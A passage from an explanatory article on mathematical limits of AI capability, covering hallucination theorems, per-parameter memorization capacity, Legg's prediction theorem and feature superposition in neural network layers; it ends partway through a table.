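# Mathematical limits on AI capability: representational capacity and the growth of problem spaces

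## What counts as a hard limit, and how problem sizes grow

Mathematical limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are bounds on what a system can learn, store or solve that follow from a proof or a calculation. Some arguments for such limits start from the model, which holds a finite set of numbers and so can represent only a limited amount. Others start from the problems, whose possible answers multiply as the problems get larger. Some writers use one argument or the other to conclude that AI systems must eventually stop improving. Whether the mathematics supports that conclusion depends a good deal on what "limit" means.

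A *hard limit* is a bound that no increase in the stated resources, usually parameters, data and computing time, can remove. A *resource limit* moves when the resource increases. For example, a model too small to hold the contents of an encyclopedia faces a resource limit, because a larger model could hold them. An example of a hard limit is that no program can decide, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop running. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and it holds regardless of how much memory or time is available.

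### Inside a language model

Most of the arguments concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model retains from its training data. The larger models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends it through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the vector. The model's *width*, m, is the number of coordinates in that vector. One run of the input through all the layers is a *forward pass*, and it produces one new token. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass applies the same number of consecutive transformations to a hard question as to an easy one.

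The model then adds the new token to the text and runs again. In a *chain of thought*, the model generates intermediate tokens, such as the lines of a calculation, and uses them as input when it produces its answer. A bound on what one forward pass can compute therefore need not hold for a model that uses a chain of thought.

### Growth rates

The *problem size*, n, measures how large an instance is, such as the number of cities on a route. The *problem space* is the set of all candidate answers or combinations that the instance allows. The number of pairs and the number of subsets come up repeatedly. Each of n items can pair with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each item is either in or out of a subset, so n items have 2ⁿ subsets.

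Computer scientists describe such growth in big-O notation. A quantity is O(n²) if, for all large enough n, it is at most some constant times n². The notation ignores constant factors and slower-growing terms, so 3n² + 50n is also O(n²). For the same reason, it doesn't give the number of seconds a computation takes.

| Number of steps | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Largest n after the computing budget doubles |
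|---|---|---|---|---|
| n (one per item) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2n |
| n(n − 1)/2 (one per pair) | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 | about 1.41n |
| 2ⁿ (one per subset) | 1,024 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 1.07 × 10³⁰¹ | n + 1 |

A short calculation gives the last column. When a problem of size n takes n² steps, doubling the available steps raises the largest manageable size from n to √2 × n, or about 1.41n. When it takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling them gives 2ⁿ⁺¹, enough for one more item. Ten doublings multiply the available steps by 1,024. Starting from n = 100, they raise the manageable size to 102,400 when the number of steps grows linearly, to 3,200 when it grows quadratically, and to 110 when it grows as 2ⁿ.

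Quadratic growth is much slower than exponential growth. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to list the subsets of 100 items, but under a microsecond to list the pairs among a million items. Quadratic growth can still demand a lot of computation, as in the attention step of a transformer (the standard design for language models), but each increase in hardware continues to make noticeably larger problems feasible.

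A problem can have a large problem space and still be easy to solve. For example, a set of n positive and negative numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, but finding the one with the largest sum takes only n steps, because the solution is to keep the positive numbers. Showing that a problem is hard requires a *lower bound*, a proof that every method of solving it needs at least a stated amount of some resource. The running time of the best known method does not prove this, since someone may find a faster one. Most experts believe that no fast method solves all instances of an NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

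Most such results also concern the *worst case*, the hardest instance of a given size. Insertion sort, a simple procedure for ordering a list, swaps neighbors until every item is in place. It makes 499,500 swaps, one for each pair, to sort 1,000 items in reverse order, but only one swap if the list has just two neighbors out of order. The quadratic bound is correct, but a user whose lists are nearly sorted will rarely need that many swaps. The typical case depends on which instances occur in practice and how often, which the theorem does not specify.

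### Four strengths of claim

Claims about limits also differ in how many systems they cover. A limit on one trained model is the easiest to demonstrate and the least informative. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. This result doesn't establish whether a differently trained model would make the same mistake.

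A limit on an architecture covers every model of a given design, whatever its training, but it may not hold if the part of the design that the proof concerns is replaced. For example, a layer can represent more *features* (properties of the input, such as "mentions a dog") than it has coordinates, provided something can read them back out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a single linear map needs a width (number of coordinates) nearly quadratic in the number of features active at once to recover every combination of them. Sparse optimization, which looks for a small set of active features that explains the layer's vector, needs a width that is only linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor, so the quadratic requirement doesn't apply to every decoder.

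A limit on any learner with given resources is stronger still. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a learner that sees examples of an unknown language and must eventually produce new valid strings. They proved that this is always possible if the candidate languages form a countable collection (one that can be put in a numbered list) and there is no deadline. *Language Generation* (2025) establishes an exponential lower bound on the number of examples required for certain finite families of formal languages, and no network design can avoid it. However, the result carries over to English only if the possibilities open to a learner of English are arranged as unhelpfully as those families.

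Turing's result limits every computer, so it gives no reason to expect AI to stall where other software would continue.

### The case for a general ceiling

The broadest version of the thesis is that language models will keep making some errors however far developers scale them. It is based on undecidability, too little data, and finite capacity. Theorems exist for all three, but they support claims of quite different strength.

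*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) gives the argument from undecidability. It defines a "hallucination" as any failure to reproduce exactly the output of a computable function. Under that definition, every computable language model hallucinates, regardless of its architecture, training data or prompting. The proof uses diagonalization, roughly as follows. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can number all possible language models, and likewise all possible questions. One then assigns a model to each question, in an order that returns to every model infinitely often, and defines the correct answer to be different from the one that model gives. Every model therefore fails on infinitely many questions.

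Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a somewhat stronger version of this theorem, then argue that it has no practical bearing because an infinite set of failures can have a tiny probability. If the number 1 comes up half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth and so on, there are infinitely many numbers above 20, but together they come up less than once in a million draws. Similarly, a model can fail on infinitely many questions that together are rarely asked. Suzuki and colleagues show that, for any set of correct answers and any distribution of questions, enough good-quality training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero.

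Their proof relies on a program that memorizes the answer to every question in its training data. With enough data, it will have seen nearly all the short questions, but the data needed grows exponentially with question length. With 27 symbols there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, so nobody could train a chatbot this way. Suzuki and colleagues accept this, and show that no method does much better without assumptions about how answers relate to each other. I find little reassurance in that result, but the rebuttal succeeds on its own terms, because it replaces uncomputability with limited data as the explanation of everyday errors.

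On data, Kalai and colleagues give the most precise result. They begin from an awkward fact for anyone who wants to prove that models must err: a model that always answers "I don't know" never does. Their theorem therefore concerns base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, where the aim is to match the distribution of a large body of text. Such a model assigns a probability to every string, and one can use those probabilities to sort strings into valid and invalid. Kalai and colleagues prove that

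error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous strings and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A well-calibrated model that misclassifies 10 percent of such statements must then get roughly 20 percent or more wrong when it generates them. A related bound ties errors to rare facts: if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should err on at least 20 percent of birthdays.

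Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A day of the year takes fewer than nine bits to record, so a shortage of parameters is unlikely to be the cause. They argue that such guesses persist after later training because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or abstaining, so a guess can only help. The error reflects both a resource limit and a choice about incentives, since it could be removed by more data on the person or by a scoring rule that made abstaining worthwhile.

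The limit on what a finite model can represent follows from counting. At 16 bits each, 600 billion parameters hold 9.6 trillion bits. An arbitrary yes-or-no function of n-bit inputs has 2ⁿ answers and takes 2ⁿ bits to record, so the parameters have enough capacity for n = 43 but not for n = 44. Doubling the number of parameters raises the maximum input length by one bit. This bound is certain for arbitrary functions, but useful functions are seldom arbitrary. For example, telling whether a number is even requires only its last digit, however long the number is.

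Much of the remaining case for a general ceiling consists of observations about particular models, for instance that they make more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones, or that they make less use of material in the middle of a long text. A later model may do better. Some arguments combine a theorem with an observation. Attention gives each of N tokens a score and divides the model's focus in proportion to the exponential of that score. If one relevant token competes with N − 1 equally irrelevant ones, its score must exceed theirs by about ln N for it to keep half the focus. This required lead grows slowly, only doubling from 6.9 for 1,000 tokens to 13.8 for a million. The formula proves that any fixed lead eventually becomes too small as the text grows, but whether training produces a growing lead has to be measured.

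Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues more narrowly that every generative task has a reliability ceiling "that no model can exceed", which depends on how much of the uncertainty about the right output the available context can resolve. Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that more context would close and a part that comes from ambiguity in the task itself. If a request fits two readings equally well and only one is wanted, no model, or person with the same information, can reliably pick the right one more than half the time. Adding parameters does not change this, but another sentence from the user might.

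## How much a model can store per parameter

A model whose parameters take up B bits in total can be in at most 2ᴮ states. If training on two different sets of facts leaves the model in the same state, it gives the same answers for both, so it gets at least one of them wrong. A model therefore needs at least K bits to reproduce whichever of 2ᴷ possible sets of facts it is trained on. With K − 10 bits, it can reproduce at most one in 1,024 of those sets.

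Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that this argument doesn't apply to one fixed collection of facts, because a programmer could write that collection into the model's design and use no parameters. The argument also gives only a maximum. A 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits, but training may use far fewer, and only experiments can show how many.

### Biographies and random strings

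Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. With 200 possible cities, 300 universities and similar lists for the other attributes, describing one person takes 47.6 bits. They wrote these facts into short biographies with varied wording and trained models on them from scratch, mostly using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They measured how much a model had learned by the probability it gave to the correct values. For example, identifying one of 200 cities takes 7.6 bits. A model that gives the correct city a probability of one half still lacks one bit, so it has learned 6.6 bits.

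When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached a peak of at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. The number and width of the layers made little difference. After further training on questions about half of the people described in the data, the models could answer questions about the other half, which shows that they could use the facts they had stored.

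These conditions were favorable, since the text contained little except the facts to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a mixture in which seven-eighths of the text described people who almost never reappeared. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for such facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful biographies reduced the drop to a factor of two.

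In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a string 704 bits. The strings contained no patterns, so a model could predict them only by memorizing them. Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. The amount each model memorized rose with the amount of data, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They regard this as a lower bound on capacity because training may not find the best possible parameters.

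Real text makes memorization harder to identify, because a model that completes a sum correctly may have learned arithmetic rather than memorized the answer. To account for this, Morris and colleagues subtract whatever a reference model trained on much more text could also predict. The remainder is information about the particular training examples. Their models memorized examples until they reached capacity. Given more data than that, they memorized less and became better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues suggest this may be because a model without room for every example has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns.

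A model probably does not have to stop improving once its storage is full. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token, so the model must have filled its storage very early in training.

### Why the measurements differ

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from what each team counted. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them, while Morris and colleagues counted every token. Training length may also contribute. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so each string in a set of a million appeared about 2,000 times. No experiment has separated these two effects.

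Other tests give lower figures. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), Nguyen, Norman and Reddy trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, some of which appeared far more often than others. They counted a string as memorized only if the model predicted at least 90 percent of its bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of parameters that developers add to a trained model.

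| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 1,000 appearances | 2 to 2.3 at the peak |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 100 appearances | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | About 3.6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings of bits | 0.5 to 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |
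| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in an adapter | At least 2.0 |

The number of bits per parameter therefore depends on the task and the training as well as the model. The main studies agree that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Extra computation does not have the same effect. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, a 2025 paper on models that run the same layers repeatedly, four passes through the layers left capacity at about 2 bits per parameter.

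Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger models memorized strings after fewer appearances. When the researchers replaced all the strings with new random ones halfway through training, the models learned the new set faster than the old one, and the largest one-layer model memorized some strings after a single appearance. A string therefore does not always need the 1,000 appearances used in the biography test.

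Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the proportional relationship. They generated random facts in the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn all of them when shown each fact up to 40,000 times. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts.

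That law cannot hold for the model as a whole. N arbitrary facts contain at least N bits, but the number of parameters in the layer grows only as the square of log N. The count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every entity and relation and grows with the number of facts. For large N, most of the information must be in that table. The experiment still suggests that longer training and better tuning can get more capacity from the layers than earlier studies did, at least in very small models.

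Kajitsuka and Sato proved a theorem, cited by Basareh and colleagues, that about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to memorize N yes-or-no labels. A million labels would then take about a thousand parameters, but by the counting argument each parameter would need about a thousand bits, while developers of language models use 16 or fewer.

### Fewer bits for each parameter

Most of those 16 bits don't store facts. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of trained models and found almost no loss at 8 bits, but at 4 bits capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. Rounded models can lose knowledge but stay fluent. *Saying, Not Knowing*, a 2026 study of small models, found that heavily rounded ones still wrote rare words they could no longer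 define.

Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that models might do better if developers used low precision during training too. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this on the same kind of biographies in *Linger and Lose* (2026). Their lowest-precision models had layers with ternary weights, which take only three values and can hold at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits each. Such a model had 36 percent of the capacity of a 16-bit model at 2.5 million parameters, but only 6 percent at 50 million.

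A storage limit would not produce that decline, because Paudel and Sheshappanavar increased the number of people in step with the number of parameters. Measurements during training showed that the larger models first learned the facts and then lost most of them. This happened because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, stayed too long in a harmful range. A different schedule raised the capacity of the 50-million-parameter model by a factor of 4.3, so the decline was largely due to the training procedure rather than a limit on ternary weights.

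### A model with a trillion parameters

A model with a trillion parameters can store 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes, at 2 bits per parameter. It can store 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter, and 125 gigabytes at the 1 bit that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for less frequent facts. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024, which is 27 gigabytes of plain text at about six characters a word, including the space. The capacity at 2 bits per parameter is about nine times that.

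The facts in a text take up less room than its wording. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold that much, and the same knowledge would fill less than 1 percent of the trillion-parameter model's capacity.

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) estimated a much lower capacity, with about a trillion parameters needed just to memorize Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. Basareh and colleagues attribute much of the difference to short training, since the models in that study kept improving well beyond the number of training passes used for the estimate. The 2024 study also found that models memorized fewer facts when they had to learn abstract skills too. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*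 (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up so much of a model's capacity that the room for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count suggests. The 250-gigabyte figure is therefore better read as optimistic for a model that also has to write and reason.

Structure can also help, because one fact may answer several questions. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) calculates that if each stored fact supports c questions, the same memory covers c times as many questions, but the limit on independent facts remains. How well models exploit this is less clear. Basareh and colleagues found that their models stored more when some facts followed from others, but the 2024 study found that models had more trouble memorizing facts together with their two-step consequences than memorizing each group separately.

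### Legg's theorem

What a model can learn to do is a separate question from how many facts it can store. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a limit on what programs can learn to predict, even with unlimited data and computing time. He considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next symbol. Such a predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that implements it.

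A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n, minus a fixed constant. To prove this, we can write a program that runs any given predictor on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is then wrong at every step. The program adds only a few lines to the predictor, so the sequence it generates is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity must be about n or higher.

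A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that starts with a billion random bits and continues with zeros forever. It fails only if it must learn *every* sequence up to that complexity.

Legg's theorem concerns the complexity a predictor must have before it sees the data, not how much it can store. Anything the predictor learns from the sequence it is given does not count toward its complexity. If a short training program computes a trillion parameters from that sequence alone, the complexity of the whole predictor is still about the length of the program. Parameters from earlier training on other data do count. If the predictor starts with too little complexity, no amount of data from the problem itself can make up for the shortage.

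In practice, the most important result in Legg's paper is that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can compute in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, so they don't include any process that a computer can simulate at a reasonable speed.

The short predictor is far too slow to use because it runs all programs up to length n for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. Legg notes that the main proof also works for measures of complexity that include computing time, so a fast predictor fails on some sequence that takes only slightly more work to generate. But the proof constructs that sequence to defeat one particular predictor, as *Hallucination is Inevitable* does with its questions, so it doesn't show how often a predictor would fail on ordinary data.

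Legg extends the bound to agents that learn from rewards, because these agents have to predict which actions will bring rewards. He also proves that, above some value of n, no consistent formal system can prove that any specific predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. He puts that value at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system. He concludes that developers of very general predictors will have to rely mainly on experiment. This is a limit on mathematical analysis rather than on the predictors.

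### Looking facts up

A model can search documents, query a database or run a calculator instead of keeping every fact in its parameters. The counting argument then applies to the model and the external store together, and adding a disk is much easier than training a larger model.

*T1* (2025) proves that, to check whether a + b = c without a tool, a model must memorize an amount of information that grows at least as fast as M³, where M sets the range of the numbers. With a tool that does the checking, this amount falls to zero. The comparison somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because M³ is the information needed to memorize a table of sums, and a model that had learned the rules of addition would need much less. Facts such as birthdays follow no rule, so looking them up does reduce what the model must memorize. Majumdar therefore counts factual questions among the tasks that supplying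 the missing context could make fully reliable.

A model that looks up information still needs knowledge in its parameters to interpret the question, detect that it lacks information, and choose a tool and a query. *Factored Agents* (2025) reports that memorizing how tools work can weaken a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt, and proposes a separate model for each task. The search must also return the right document, and systems that represent each document by a single vector cannot do this for every possible query.

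A document helps a model only if the model can use it. A textbook proof, for example, is of little use to a model that can't follow it. In Legg's setting, a list of facts doesn't help a predictor that cannot find the sequence's rule. Adding a program that generates the sequence to the database would help, but the program adds to the complexity of the combined system, so the theorem still holds.

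## How many features fit in a layer

The features that a layer represents at each token have to fit in one vector of width m, however much the model stores in its parameters. If every feature needed its own coordinate, a layer of width 4,096 could represent only 4,096 features. Real models seem to represent many more. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a search that found about 12 million features inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers who ran the search thought they had probably missed most of the model's features.

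The usual explanation is *superposition*. Each feature has a direction in the vector space instead of its own coordinate. These directions are not all perpendicular, so a layer can represent more features than it has coordinates.

### The toy model

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their network receives a list of feature values, most of them zero, and has to reproduce the list after compressing it into a shorter vector. This vector is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. To recover a feature's value, the network computes how far the vector extends in that feature's direction, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts the directions and constants to reduce the squared difference between the output and the original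 list.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one coordinate. The first feature adds 1 to the coordinate and the second subtracts 1. With ReLU, the network recovers both features correctly unless they are active together, in which case they cancel and neither is detected. If each is active in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the other, this happens once in 10,000 inputs. A network that represented only the first feature would err once in 100. ReLU is essential here because a purely linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

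Three features fit into two coordinates if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one is active, the readings for the other two are negative and ReLU sets them to zero. But if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, features settled into geometric arrangements, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Some features had a dimension of their own, others shared dimensions, and the rest were not represented, depending on how important each feature was and how often it was active.

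### How far apart the directions can be

The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. Only m directions can all be perpendicular in m dimensions. With v directions, where v is larger than m, the largest overlap is at least

√((v − m) / (m(v − 1))).

To prove this, we put the inner products of all the unit vectors in a v × v table. Its diagonal consists of v ones, so its eigenvalues sum to v. At most m of them are nonzero because the vectors have only m coordinates, and m numbers that sum to v have squares that sum to at least v²/m. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. The diagonal contributes v to that sum, so the other v(v − 1) squared entries sum to at least v(v − m)/m. Their average is therefore at least (v − m)/(m(v − 1)), and so is the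 largest of them.

A set of directions meets this bound only if every pair overlaps by the same amount, and such a set has at most m(m + 1)/2 members. Multiplying each direction by its own transpose gives a symmetric m × m matrix, and for equal-angle directions these matrices are linearly independent. The space of symmetric m × m matrices has m(m + 1)/2 dimensions, so there can be at most that many directions.

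In three dimensions, the cap is six directions. A regular icosahedron has 12 corners, and the lines through opposite corners give six directions. Each pair meets at about 63.4 degrees, an overlap of 0.447, which matches the formula's value of √(3/15). For a width of 4,096, the cap is 8,390,656 directions with an overlap of about 0.016, but no arrangement at this width reaches that cap.

This quadratic limit on features applies only to arrangements with equal angles and the smallest possible overlap. A network that can tolerate slightly more overlap has room for far more directions. In a layer of width m, two random directions overlap by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Among v random directions, the expected number of pairs that exceed ε is therefore less than v²e^(−mε²/2). If v is no larger than e^(mε²/4), this is below 1, so some set of v directions has no such pair. For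 a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.2, that guarantees room for about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions, and doubling the width squares the number. At a tolerance of 0.1, the same argument guarantees only about 28,000.

The number of bits in the vector is not much of an obstacle either. At 16 bits per coordinate, a vector of width 4,096 has 65,536 bits, while specifying which 100 of a trillion features are active takes about 3,500 bits.

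### Reading the features back

The reading for one feature picks up a contribution from every other active feature that overlaps it. If k other features are active and each overlaps the first by up to ε, these contributions can total as much as kε. An overlap of 0.2 does little harm when two features are active, but five active features can make a sixth appear present when it is not. The width a layer needs therefore depends on how many features are active at once and on the decoder, the procedure that recovers them.

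In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied the simplest decoder, which computes each feature's value as a fixed weighted sum of the coordinates, and required it to be accurate for every combination of k active features. Keeping the overlap between any two feature directions below ε/k is enough to keep the total error below ε. Random directions achieve this at a width of order k² log v, where v is the number of features.

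A decoder can read a feature along a direction other than the feature's own. For example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap heavily without causing errors if the readout for "cat" is perpendicular to the direction for "happy", and vice versa. Garg and colleagues prove that this freedom reduces the required width very little, since any linear readout needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) × log(v/k).

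When k of a layer's v features are active, sparse optimization can recover their values exactly at a width of order k log(v/k). It chooses the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed vector. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width this method needs and roughly quadruples the width a linear readout needs. For both methods, the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer can represent a very large number of features if only a small fraction are active on any one token.

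The linear result seems more relevant to a language model, because the next layer starts with a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function and can't carry out a lengthy search in that step. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and a nonlinear function to the readout does not greatly increase the number of features it can recover.

However, their requirement covers the worst case. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the decoder from the toy model with features that are either present or absent. The decoder is guaranteed to identify every combination of up to about √m active features. If the active features are selected at random and the decoder only has to succeed with high probability, the number rises to order m/log v. For a width m of 4,096 and v = 8.4 million features, these formulas give 64 and roughly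 260, ignoring constant factors. Much of the width required by the quadratic scaling is therefore needed only for combinations that may hardly ever occur. Shi and colleagues also warn that a guarantee for all inputs can differ greatly from average accuracy, and that a feature may be present in a layer even if a linear readout fails to find it.

### Computing new features

A layer also has to compute new features from those it receives. A later layer might need the feature "French legal text", which is present only if "French" and "legal text" both are. Adler and Shavit studied networks that compute a list of v such combinations, with both the inputs and the results in superposition. Computing v features takes a width of at least order √(v log v), whereas storing them takes a width of order log v if only a few are active at once.

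The same bound holds for the simpler task of rearranging v features into an order that the parameters specify. There are v! possible orders, so the counting argument that limits stored facts also applies here, and the parameters must hold at least log₂(v!) bits, or roughly v log₂ v. For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits. A single m × m matrix of 16-bit parameters must have a width m of at least 1,075 to hold that many. A matrix of width 4,096 can rearrange at most about 12 million features.

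Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their bound, with a width of order √v log v. They conclude that a network's parameter count is a better guide than its width to how many features it can compute. Adding layers adds parameters, so the limit on width holds only for a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision.

The bound also applies to a design that must be able to compute *any* list of combinations, depending on its parameters. A network built for one particular list may be much smaller. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Kaarel Hänni and others that computes every pairwise combination of d features with a width of order √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, far more than the general bound would allow at that width. The bound doesn't apply here because the list is always "all pairs", so the parameters don't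 have to specify it.

These constructions are a poor guide to the size of real networks. For a related construction, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. Training also may not find the parameters that a proof shows to exist. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs, and it appeared to do better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others. A later analysis found that this advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training target and disappeared without that mixing. When a third team changed the training objective to penalize large errors more heavily, the network did learn to share its neurons among all 100 inputs.

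### Loss and width

Overlap also affects how much a model improves as it gets wider. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They varied the amount of superposition without changing the data by adjusting training to push the lengths of the feature directions toward 1 or toward 0.

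With weak superposition, the network represents the most common features and ignores the others. Its loss (average error) depends on how often the ignored features occur. If the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α − 1), where m is the layer's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 percent.

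With strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and its errors come from the overlap between them. The squared overlaps and the loss both shrink as 1/m, where m is the layer's width, so doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this scaling for a wide range of feature frequency patterns, and the loss fell even faster when the frequencies were very uneven.

They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features and took their directions from the matrix that converts a model's final vector into scores for the next token. Squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's exponent of 1. For the Chinchilla models,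 which DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

An exponent of 0.91 means that doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the loss that depends on width. The rest doesn't shrink as width grows, and Liu and colleagues suggest that part of it reflects real uncertainty about which word comes next. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as m^2.52, so each doubling of the width required nearly six times as many parameters. Under the formula, loss keeps falling as width grows, so the limit comes from the resources needed for the added parameters.

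Shi and colleagues caution that the 1/m prediction assumes that the directions spread out roughly evenly and that the frequencies are not too skewed. They also note that treating tokens as features is one interpretation of the final matrix, and that measurements there don't establish what causes the loss in the rest of the network. They recommend testing whether overlap predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature frequencies.

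The wider models in these families also have more layers, so a fit against width can't separate the effect of width from that of the processing in those layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model leaves out this processing, which probably adds to the loss too. They observe that models above 70 billion parameters have grown mainly by adding layers, and expect the processing in those layers to matter more at that size.

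### Is there a critical width?

Two papers from 2026 propose a critical width below which a layer has to leave out some features. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore trained toy models on 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active at once. The narrow models represented some features and dropped others, even though no feature was more useful than another. Wider models represented more features, until every feature had a direction.

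Dropping a feature causes an error that doesn't depend on the layer's width, while representing it causes interference that decreases as the layer gets wider. Representing every feature becomes worthwhile at a critical width that grows as k log(v/k), the same rate as the width that sparse optimization needs. For k = 50 active features out of v = 10,000, the expression gives 265, but the theory leaves a constant factor open. At least in the toy model, extra width hardly reduces the loss until the layer reaches the critical width, after which the loss falls as 1/m, where m is the width.

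In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) apply a similar idea to distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". They argue that a student below the critical width must lose some of the teacher's features and that no training method can recover them. Their teacher was Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's vectors down into features, and counted 28,665 features in one layer, with an average of 218.3 active at once. This gives a critical width of 218.3 × ln(28,665/218.3), or about 1,065. They trained five students with the same number of layers as the teacher.

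| Student's width | Features lost, according to the formula | Remaining difference from the teacher (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
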